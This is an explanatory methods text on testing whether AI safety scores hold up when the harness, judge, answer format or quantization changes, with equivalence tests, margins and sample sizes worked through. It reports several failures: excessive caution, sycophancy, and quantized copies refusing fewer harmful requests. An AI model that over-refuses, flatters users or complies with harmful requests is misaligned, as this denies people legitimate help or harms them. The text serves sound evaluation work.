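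The critic's lower score on BBQ shows why a drop in a safety score needs interpreting. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, and for the rest the right answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages without the answer but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contained it. A follow-up experiment compared three four-call chains that differed only in their review instructions. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful warnings about bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the share of "unknown" replies on passages that contained the answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. BBQ counts these replies as failures, but they look more like excessive caution than bias.

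### Answer options that never reached the workers

Splitting the task hurt results most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, both multiple-choice tests. When Gringras logged the text that reached each call, he found that the model usually left out the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the step that split the task, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call, which received the options, had to convert their answers into a letter.

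To test this explanation, he gave the options back to every worker, on 100 questions from each of the two benchmarks:

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Splitting | Splitting with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
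| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to account for nearly all of Opus's loss and none of Llama's. These shares are approximate because the workers were also told to consider the options, and that instruction could have had its own effect. Longer reasoning is a less likely cause. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking five models to reason step by step without splitting the task changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while splitting it lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

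Someone who sends multiple-choice questions through this harness would get more false answers when it splits them, so the drop is real for that person. But most products don't ask multiple-choice questions, and for them the drop is weak evidence that the model has become less truthful. Evaluators can also check the same logs for a more serious loss, because a harness that drops answer options might also drop a safety instruction or the sentence that shows a request is harmful. In this study, words from the system prompt reached all the workers, though that doesn't show that the workers followed the instructions.

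### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items

If a harness can turn a multiple-choice question into an open one, it matters how much the format changes the score by itself. Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in both formats, for a total of 4,400 responses:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
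| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, which is more than most of the harness effects. The scorer changed along with the format. Software extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, and a model judged the open-ended ones. The differences therefore combine the effects of format and scorer, and they don't show which format is closer to the model's real behavior. The control on facts about AI had only ten items, so its difference of −1.0 is compatible with anything from −16 to +15.

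Correcting every open-ended score by the same amount would not solve the problem, because the effect varies by model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% in multiple choice and 60.0% in the open format, a gain of 2.9 points. Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, a gain of 32.9 points that moved it from behind GPT-5.2 to ahead of it.

Smaller details of format also matter. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and varied one part of the prompt at a time without changing its meaning. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols labeling the options changed the answers more than rewording the question did. These were not safety tests, but many safety benchmarks use the same kinds of instructions and labels.

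When the format stayed fixed, a harness had little effect on the total number of safe or correct answers. In one arm of the 4,400-response experiment, three model calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. In multiple choice, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this harness. In the open format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

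### What the averages hide

Splitting questions into sub-questions changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points across all the responses. But the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. The final answer was sycophantic in 74.6% of cases with this repetition and 60.3% of cases without it. Gringras found this association after the fact, and it does not show that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

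The study also divides up the variation in the safe-or-unsafe labels. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of it and the choice of harness 0.5%. The harness still matters despite its small share. Each label is either zero or one, so individual labels vary a lot, and a shift in the average can explain only a small part of that variation. The pooled rates of the four configurations were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. Expressed as proportions, these rates have a variance of about 0.0009, compared with about 0.19 for the individual labels. A harness that causes 7 additional failures per 100 questions therefore explains only about half a percent of the variation. The benchmark's share is large partly because the tests differ in difficulty. Models passed 90.8% of BBQ items in direct calls and 33.8% of sycophancy items. For one pairing of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst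 configurations reached 47.5 points.

To assess whether a single score averaged over benchmarks and harnesses can tell safer models from less safe ones, Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient. It is 1 if differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and harnesses, and 0 if they depend entirely on the ones the tester chose. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Because the analysis included only five models, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the average score is useless or very good.

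The study measures only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal on established benchmarks, and does not test help with weapons or cyberattacks, or deception by agents. Its harnesses are also simple. In tool-using runs, the harness called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with a usable log contained one, so about three quarters of these runs were close to direct calls. The small effect of the loop may therefore not carry over to agents that search the web or edit files. Opus 4.6 also built much of the test software and was one of the models tested. Without Opus, the loss from splitting shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the small effects of the loop and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

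### Judge errors that differ between configurations

A judge does not have to be perfect for a comparison, but its errors have to be the same in both configurations. Let *R* be the true harmful compliance rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is

*sR* + *f*(1 − *R*).

Suppose the behavior's true rate, *R*, is 10% in both configurations, and the judge detects 90% of real cases (*s*). If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the other replies (*f*) in the tested configuration, the measured rate is 10.8%. If a new harness makes replies wordier and *f* rises to 7%, the measured rate becomes 15.3%, an apparent shift of 4.5 points with no change in behavior. If *s* and *f* had stayed the same, the judge's errors could not have created a shift, but they would have shrunk a real one to *s* −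 *f*, or 88%, of its true size.

Keyword rules, which search a reply for phrases such as "I cannot", are especially vulnerable because a change of harness or quantization can change how a model words its replies. An earlier version of Gringras's study used such rules. When he replaced them with a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the two methods agreed poorly on 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword rules would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For instance, 39.3% of workers' answers were counted as leaking information under the keyword rules, against 4.4% under the model judge. DeepSeek weakened by 14.2 points on borderline requests under the keyword rules, but moved 3.6 points in the other direction under the model judge.

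Model judges disagree with each other too. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had three models judge the same conversations for deception, with 120 conversations from each tested system. The table shows the percentage that each judge considered acceptable:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 as tested system | Opus 4.7 as tested system | Grok 4.3 as tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
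| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first or last depending on the judge. Even the two judges with similar rates, 82% and 80%, labeled 26 of those 120 conversations differently. Repeating the GPT-5.5 judge five times moved its rate only between 81% and 83%, so the disagreement is not random noise. The written standard also affects the rate. The same judge accepted about 80% of the conversations when Fogliato and colleagues told it to flag any plausible evidence of deception, and more than 90% when they told it to flag only unambiguous evidence.

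A tester comparing two configurations should therefore use the same judge and instructions for both, then repeat the labeling with a judge from another developer. If the difference between the configurations changes sign with the second judge, the test has not established which one is safer.

### Judges that change version

An old test result may come from a judge that its developer has since replaced. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They found three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

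- The level moved. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. A correction to the scores can repair the average.
- The order changed. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No correction to the old scores can recover the new order, so the tester has to score the items again.
- The judge stopped discriminating. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. The tester should not use this judge for the task.

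Zhang and Yang propose auditing the new judge before relying on it, using about 200 calls on items of known quality to find out which kind of change has occurred. They settled the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, and their items were proposals with graded scores, not replies labeled safe or unsafe. Their numbers may therefore not transfer to safety tests, but the distinction between kinds of change should. A safety judge that could no longer tell safe replies from unsafe ones might call nearly every reply safe, which would make two configurations look equivalent even if they weren't.

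If the tester still has the old replies, a simpler solution is to have one version of the judge label the replies from both configurations. This isn't possible if the tester kept only the old labels, which is a good reason to store the full text of every reply.

### Length caps and blinding

A limit on reply length can affect one configuration more than another. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers, and a judge may call a reply safe if the limit cuts it off before the harmful part. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct calls and 2,048 for harnesses but mistakenly applied the lower limit to both. He excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had hit the limit. On XSTest and OR-Bench, 42% of Gemini's logged final calls ran to at least 1,000 tokens, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's.

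How a tester treats unusable answers can also change a conclusion. In the multiple-choice tests, the tool-using loop lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if answers the software could not read counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out. A tester should count the truncated and unreadable replies in each configuration and report the change in score both with them counted as unsafe and with them left out.

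Blinding means hiding from the judge which configuration produced a reply. Gringras gave each reply a random identifier and removed traces of the harness, the model's reasoning and anything that identified the model. Only the 19.3% of responses that a model judged needed this step. Software scored the rest by extracting a letter, so there was no judgment to bias. In tests of agents, the harm can be in a tool call, and removing the tool calls to blind the judge would also remove the evidence. The tester could instead convert the actions from both configurations into one plain format.

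### Checks to run before trusting a shift

As a basic precaution, the tester should use the same wording, answer options, length limit and judge in both configurations. They should also log the full text the model receives in each call, because a harness can change the question after the tester sends it. If the new product will use a different format from the old test, the tester should first run both formats in the old configuration. Otherwise, they could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the harness.

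The tester should also read raw pairs of responses, starting with prompts whose label changed. Gringras found two serious errors this way in a side experiment on commercial agent frameworks. In one, the scoring software read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a choice of option I, which widened the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48. In the other, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model chose "unknown" and the frameworks appeared to make every model severely biased. The main study's scoring software avoided the first error because it accepted only letters that were real options for the benchmark.

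Relabeling a sample by hand gives an estimate of the judge's errors in each configuration. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 200 replies as harmful in the tested configuration and 32 of 200 in the new one, a shift of 6 points. A person who doesn't know which configuration each reply came from reads all 52 flagged replies and confirms 18 of the 20 and 19 of the 32. The confirmed rates are 9% and 9.5%, so most of the shift came from the judge's errors. The person should also read some unflagged replies, because the judge may have missed harmful ones. If they read 50 from each configuration and find no harmful ones, up to about 6% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful, or around 10 per configuration. Ruling out a difference of a few points therefore takes a larger sample. Gringras used other models to check the labels and acknowledges that a blinded human check would be stronger.

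Finally, the tester should include a control task with no safety content, such as factual questions in the same format and with the same scorer. If the control score drops as much as the safety score, the likely cause is something general, such as lost text, unreadable answers or weaker reasoning. The tester should compare both the average score and the individual labels on the control. In Gringras's 500-question control on facts about AI, splitting lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points but reversed 30.9% of the labels, a larger share than on any of the safety benchmarks.

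## Setting a margin and a sample size

A comparison can pass all these checks and still be too small to detect an important change. Suppose a tester sends the same 20 harmful prompts to a model in two configurations. The model gives 2 harmful answers in the tested configuration, and the same 2 plus 3 more in the new one. The harmful compliance rate rose from 10% to 25%, but the usual significance test gives *p* = 0.25, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The tester could truthfully report "no significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean that the model is as safe as before.

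The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two rates were really the same. A high value means that the results would be unsurprising if nothing had changed. With only 20 prompts, they would also be unsurprising if the rate had doubled. The test may have lacked the power to detect a real effect, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. Claiming equivalence because a test found no significant difference is a common mistake in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or concluded equivalence. The researchers made this mistake in 67% of the reports, and used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand in only 23%.

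Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring the tester to show that the data rule out any shift larger than the equivalence margin. The method comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

### The paired comparison

The tester sends the same prompts to both configurations, so each prompt has two labels. Here is an invented example with 600 harmful prompts, in which every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer:

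| | Refusal in new configuration | Harmful answer in new configuration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in tested configuration | 498 | 24 | 522 |
| Harmful answer in tested configuration | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 516 | 84 | 600 |

The harmful compliance rate rose from 13% to 14%. Of the 600 items, 24 changed to harmful compliance and 18 changed away from it. The shift is therefore (24 − 18)/600, or +1.0 point, and the churn, which counts changes in both directions, is (24 + 18)/600, or 7%.

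The tester can check for a difference with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the 42 prompts whose label changed. If both configurations had the same underlying rate, each of these prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 18 would then be 0.44, so the difference is not significant.

To test for equivalence, the tester needs an interval around the shift. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance of a paired difference, which gives a standard error of

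√((churn − shift²)/*n*) = √((0.07 − 0.01²)/600) = 0.0108,

or 1.08 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the shift, from about −0.8 to +2.8 points. If this interval lies entirely inside the margin, the configurations are equivalent. With a margin of 3 points they are. With a margin of 2 the result is undecided, because the data are compatible both with no shift at all and with a shift of 2.8.

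This procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test is used to rule out a shift of +3 points or more, and the other to rule out a shift of −3 points or less. Each test allows a 5% chance of error, so the matching interval leaves out 5% at each end and covers 90%, not the more familiar 95%.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because most prompts get the same label under both configurations. If the tester had treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, the interval would have run from −2.2 to +4.2, and the configurations would not have passed even with a margin of 4 points.

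A few details can change the result:

- The exact McNemar test is cautious and can miss real differences. With five or fewer changed labels, it can't reach significance at the 5% level even if all of them changed in the same direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. In a medical example with a split of 7 to 1, it gives 0.039 instead of 0.070. In the example above, it gives 0.36 instead of 0.44.
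- Both tests assume that the prompts are independent. If the 600 prompts were really 100 requests in six phrasings each, and all six phrasings always behaved alike, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide. The tester should then calculate the interval by resampling whole requests, as Kaya did for a benchmark with several versions of 120 questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted McNemar test for such groups.
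- If the deployed model samples its replies, the tester can collect several per prompt and compare the shares that are harmful. A prompt that goes from 3 harmful replies in 10 to 4 in 10 then has a difference of 0.1. The variance of these differences takes the place of churn in the calculations.

### Four possible results

The McNemar test and the equivalence test test different hypotheses, so their results can combine in four ways. Kübler and colleagues measured Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 capability questions, and their results include three of the four combinations. They did not set a margin, so the table applies a 2-point margin to their figures.

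| What changed | Accuracy lost, in points | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent at 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations in 8 bits (FP8) | −0.04 | −0.35 to +0.27 | No | Yes |
| Attention and its stored values in 8 bits | 0.79 | +0.48 to +1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in 4 bits | 1.73 | +1.37 to +2.09 | Yes | Not shown |

In the fourth combination, the results show neither a significant difference nor equivalence, as in the invented example with a 2-point margin. This usually means the test was too small.

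The middle row is possible because a large test can detect a difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, provides another example. Four of its twelve models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

The same data can pass an equivalence test at one margin and fail it at another. In a test of language models as math tutors, *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compared 15 pairs of conditions. Only three pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but all 15 were with a margin of 10. The tester therefore has to declare the margin in advance.

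Kaya used this procedure for refusals, with a margin of 5 points set in advance. On 562 harmful requests, a model judge's labels gave a 90% interval of −3.0 to +3.0 for the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, so the copy was equivalent to the original within that margin. A person labeled a much smaller set of replies, and those labels gave an interval of −9.1 to +10.7, which was too wide to show whether the two were equivalent.

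### How many prompts the test needs

The tester can calculate the number of prompts before running the test. The standard error is roughly √(churn/*n*), and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors beyond the measured shift. If the true shift is zero, the measured shift will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The test therefore has an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the margin is at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors wide, which gives

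*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / margin².

Churn and margin are proportions here, so 5 points is 0.05. If the tester only wants to rule out a loss of safety, the measured shift can be too high but not too low, and 0.842 replaces 1.282:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin².

| Churn | Margin | Prompts to rule out a shift either way | Prompts to rule out only a loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
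| 5% | 5 points | 172 | 124 |
| 5% | 2 points | 1,071 | 773 |
| 10% | 5 points | 343 | 248 |
| 10% | 3 points | 952 | 687 |
| 10% | 2 points | 2,141 | 1,546 |
| 10% | 1 point | 8,564 | 6,183 |
| 20% | 5 points | 686 | 495 |
| 20% | 2 points | 4,282 | 3,092 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, and doubling the churn doubles it.

Published tables sometimes use the smaller constant for both purposes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) does so for a two-sided margin. With that many prompts, two identical configurations would pass only 60% of the time, not the stated 80%, so Singh's sample sizes should be about 39% larger. Lakens and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) both use the larger constant.

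These numbers are minimums because they assume a true shift of zero. Any real shift uses up part of the margin and leaves less room for noise. With 10% churn and a 3-point margin, the test needs 952 prompts if the true shift is zero, about 1,550 if it is 1 point and about 6,200 if it is 2. If it is 3 points, no number of prompts will be enough, as intended, because the shift is as large as the margin.

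The tester also has to estimate the churn, which they can do with a small pilot, but the estimate will be imprecise. If 10 labels out of 100 change, the true churn could easily be from 5% to 18%, so it is safer to plan for a figure near the top of that range. Prompt difficulty is a poor guide to churn. Singh found median churn of 14.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. At a 2-point margin, the easier test needs about 3,000 questions and the harder one about 1,040.

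A tester with a fixed set of prompts may want to know what margin the set can support. The company in the earlier laptop example planned to claim a limit of 3 points based on 200 prompts. To have an 80% chance of showing this in both directions, it would need churn of about 2% or less. With 10% churn, 200 prompts support a margin of only about 6.5 points. The company limited its claim to "these 200 prompts", and if decoding is greedy, it could check that claim by counting. But its users will write other prompts, and a claim that covers those has to treat the 200 as a sample.

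Testers can save effort by leaving out prompts whose results almost never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question benchmark, with some randomness in its answers. They then dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights. Dropping stable prompts makes the shift larger in percentage terms, so the tester has to adjust the margin. A shift of 6 prompts is 1 point out of 600 but 2 points out of 300. The shortcut is also risky for a large change, such as a new harness, which could affect prompts that stay stable under small random variations.

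Testing many configurations requires more prompts for each. Suppose a company wants to show that all 18 of its configurations are equivalent to the tested one. If they really are, and each test independently has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 18 pass is under 2%. To raise this to 80%, each test would need about twice as many prompts. If the company instead runs 18 independent tests for a difference at the 5% level, and there are no real differences, it has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should use a stricter cutoff.

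### Churn in published comparisons

Singh collected published results for individual questions from 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons was 3.85. The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, in which the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

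These are capability tests, so the figures don't predict churn in refusals. They do show that many answers can change even when the net change is small, and the number of changed answers determines how large the test needs to be. But the ratio of churn to net change depends heavily on test length. Most of the comparisons cover single MMLU subjects, many with few questions. On a 100-question test with 12% churn, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 2.3 points, so the ratio would also be about 5. A longer test would produce a higher ratio even if the models behaved the same way, so the ratio doesn't mean that compression does five times as much damage as the scores suggest.

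Singh also audited 16 claims, from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was about as good as its original. None declared a numerical margin in advance, and ten gave no number at all, only words such as "negligible". None of the sources released the individual results needed to repeat the comparison. Five claims contained too little information to assess. Of the other eleven, ten rested on tests that were comfortably large enough for a 2-point margin, and one was borderline. The sample is too small to describe the field, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

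To make a claim about a quantization method, a tester has to make and test several copies, because copies made with the same method can score differently. Singh made 4-bit copies of four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of calibration text, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, whether GPTQ or AWQ scored better depended on the calibration sample. MMLU scores varied between calibration samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the limited number of questions would explain. More prompts would narrow the interval for one copy, but they would not show how another copy behaves.

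### Choosing a margin by severity

In drug trials, the margin is the largest difference doctors would consider acceptable. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises researchers to justify the margin in advance and to set it below the benefit the existing drug has shown over a placebo. Otherwise a new drug could pass with none of that benefit. Likewise, if safety training reduced a model's harmful compliance rate from 40% to 10%, a copy could lose that entire reduction and still pass with a 30-point margin.

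When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. That is reasonable for a psychologist with a limited number of volunteers but a poor rule for safety, because the company that spends the least on testing would get the most lenient standard.

A better starting point is the number of additional harmful answers that the margin would allow. In this invented example, a company estimates how many harmful requests of each kind it receives and how many additional harmful answers it could tolerate:

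| Kind of request | Requests per month | Tolerable additional harmful answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting messages | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 points |
| Help with fraud | 5,000 | 100 | 2 points |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 50 | 0 | None |

The calculation is rough because test prompts are often harder than users' requests, but it makes the company state what it is accepting. The last row has no margin because no increase is tolerable, and a test of average rates can't show that there was no increase.

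The company should test each kind of harm separately. In the 600-prompt example, the net increase was 6 harmful answers, or 1 point. If all 6 had been among 30 prompts about weapons, the shift for that category would have been 20 points, and the overall result would still have passed with a margin of 3 points. Adding prompts that the model refuses in every configuration can also hide a shift, since 600 of them would halve the overall figure without making the model safer. A margin is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of prompts, and the tester should fix both together.

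How strict a margin is also depends on the original rate. A margin of 3 points is fairly strict if the tested configuration answers 30% of the prompts harmfully, but if it answers 1% harmfully, the same margin would allow the rate to quadruple. When the original rate is low, the tester can add an upper limit on the new rate itself.

In published safety comparisons, Kaya chose a margin of 5 points for quantized copies and Gringras chose 2 for harnesses, so a copy that passed Kaya's test might not pass with Gringras's margin. Even with a strict margin, safety can erode if a company makes several changes in a row and compares each version only with the previous one.

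### Margins in one direction

A company that doesn't mind if its quantized copy gives fewer harmful answers can use a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out an increase beyond the margin. In the 600-prompt example, the upper end of the interval is +2.8, so the copy passes with a 3-point margin no matter how far the interval extends below zero. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that such tests need fewer participants for the same power. With 10% churn and a 2-point margin, the company would need 1,546 prompts instead of 2,141.

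The company should set a second one-sided margin, for over-refusal on harmless prompts, and require the copy to meet both. It has to choose the direction, like the rest of the claim, before seeing the results.

A two-sided test is better when the tester wants to use the old result to describe the new configuration. A large fall in harmful answers would be welcome, but it would also make the old rate inaccurate for the new configuration.

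### Null comparisons and known failures

Kübler and colleagues ran four null comparisons (changes that should not matter) on the same Llama model and the same capability questions:

| Change | Labels changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different inference engine | 2.8% | +0.08 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 |

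All four changed some labels, but none significantly reduced accuracy. In a similar set-up, 2.5% churn after a small change to the system prompt would not be evidence that the new prompt had any effect. The different type of GPU raised accuracy by 0.53 points on one of the six benchmarks, so even a null comparison can noticeably change the result on a small set of questions.

Churn above the null level doesn't prove that safety has deteriorated either. In the earlier table, the FP8 copy changed 8.7% of the labels and lost no accuracy, while storing attention values in 8 bits changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. They differ only in the balance between improvements and losses. A rule that rejected any copy with more than 5% churn would have rejected both.

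When Kaya ran the same model twice on one machine with greedy decoding, all 100 replies were identical. With that as the null, any churn would look meaningful, so Kaya used 8-bit copies as the null for 4-bit ones. For a change of harness, the tester could compare two versions of the harness that differ only in something trivial, such as the name of a log file. If the deployed model samples its replies, the tester should repeat the old configuration with new random seeds.

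The evaluation software can also produce churn. Singh kept one full-precision model fixed and varied the software's settings one at a time. Each variation changed between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many labels as quantizing the model did. In one case, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same model outputs.

If a null comparison fails the equivalence test, the tester should find out why before testing the real change. The test might have too few prompts, or the two runs might differ in a way the tester did not intend. A null comparison is also an easy way to find the minimum churn to plan for.

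A tester also needs to know that the test could detect a loss of safety. Medical researchers call this assay sensitivity, and *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists its absence as one reason a failure to find a difference doesn't establish non-inferiority. The tester can check for it by including a configuration known to be less safe, such as a copy of the model with its refusal training removed. If that copy also passes, the prompts are too easy or the judge is missing harmful answers, and a pass for the quantized model or new harness isn't evidence that safety survived.

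### Failures too rare to count

The formula doesn't work when no labels change. For example, if neither configuration gives a harmful answer to any of 500 prompts, the shift and the churn are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the tester had proved the configurations identical.

A simple alternative is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If something happens in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*. If none of 500 prompts gets a harmful answer, the upper limit is 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. The rule also applies to changes. If none of 500 prompts goes from a refusal to a harmful answer, the true rate of such changes could still be 0.6%.

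| Harm rate to rule out | Prompts needed, with no harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Suppose they are unsure whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish them. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances are 0.5% and 7.4%, and a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, but no practical number of prompts is enough for sufficiently rare ones.

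A targeted attack can be more informative. In Kaur's illustrative case, a red team's method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. In practice, these success rates are hard to know, and a method that works equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way.

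For the most serious harms, then, the tester should spend more of the budget on skilled attacks against the new configuration than on extra benchmark prompts. If an attack succeeds and the tester can reproduce it, they don't need a significance test to show that the failure exists. They should then try the same attack on the old configuration, with the same number of attempts, because the failure may predate the change.

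## Testing a quantized copy

Published safety tests of 4-bit copies contradict each other, even for the same quantization method. In June 2026, one study found that AWQ and GPTQ copies often refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original model. Another found that AWQ copies usually give no more harmful answers than the original. Before relying on either result, a tester needs to know what could explain the difference.

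### Conflicting results at 4 bits

For *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar tested six open models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Each of the study's 51 rows is one model in one format: 6 baselines, 34 GGUF copies, 5 AWQ copies and 6 GPTQ copies. Each row covers about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar looked for rows in which quality rose or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. There were nine, shown here with their changes in points:

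| Model | Format | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

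The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. The table includes seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. Of the other four, the two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, and the remaining two are copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

GGUF copies did much better at moderate precision. At Q5_K_M, a 5-bit level, the refusal rate measured by the study's judge moved by at most 2.7 points in all six models. The refusal changes in the table are all whole multiples of 1/220, so they probably rest on 220 prompts. With churn of 5% to 10%, that many prompts can support a margin of about 4 to 6 points. The 5-bit result is therefore good evidence against a large loss of refusals but weak evidence against a small one.

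Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 2,000 responses from each of the 161 resulting configurations. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's harmful compliance rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

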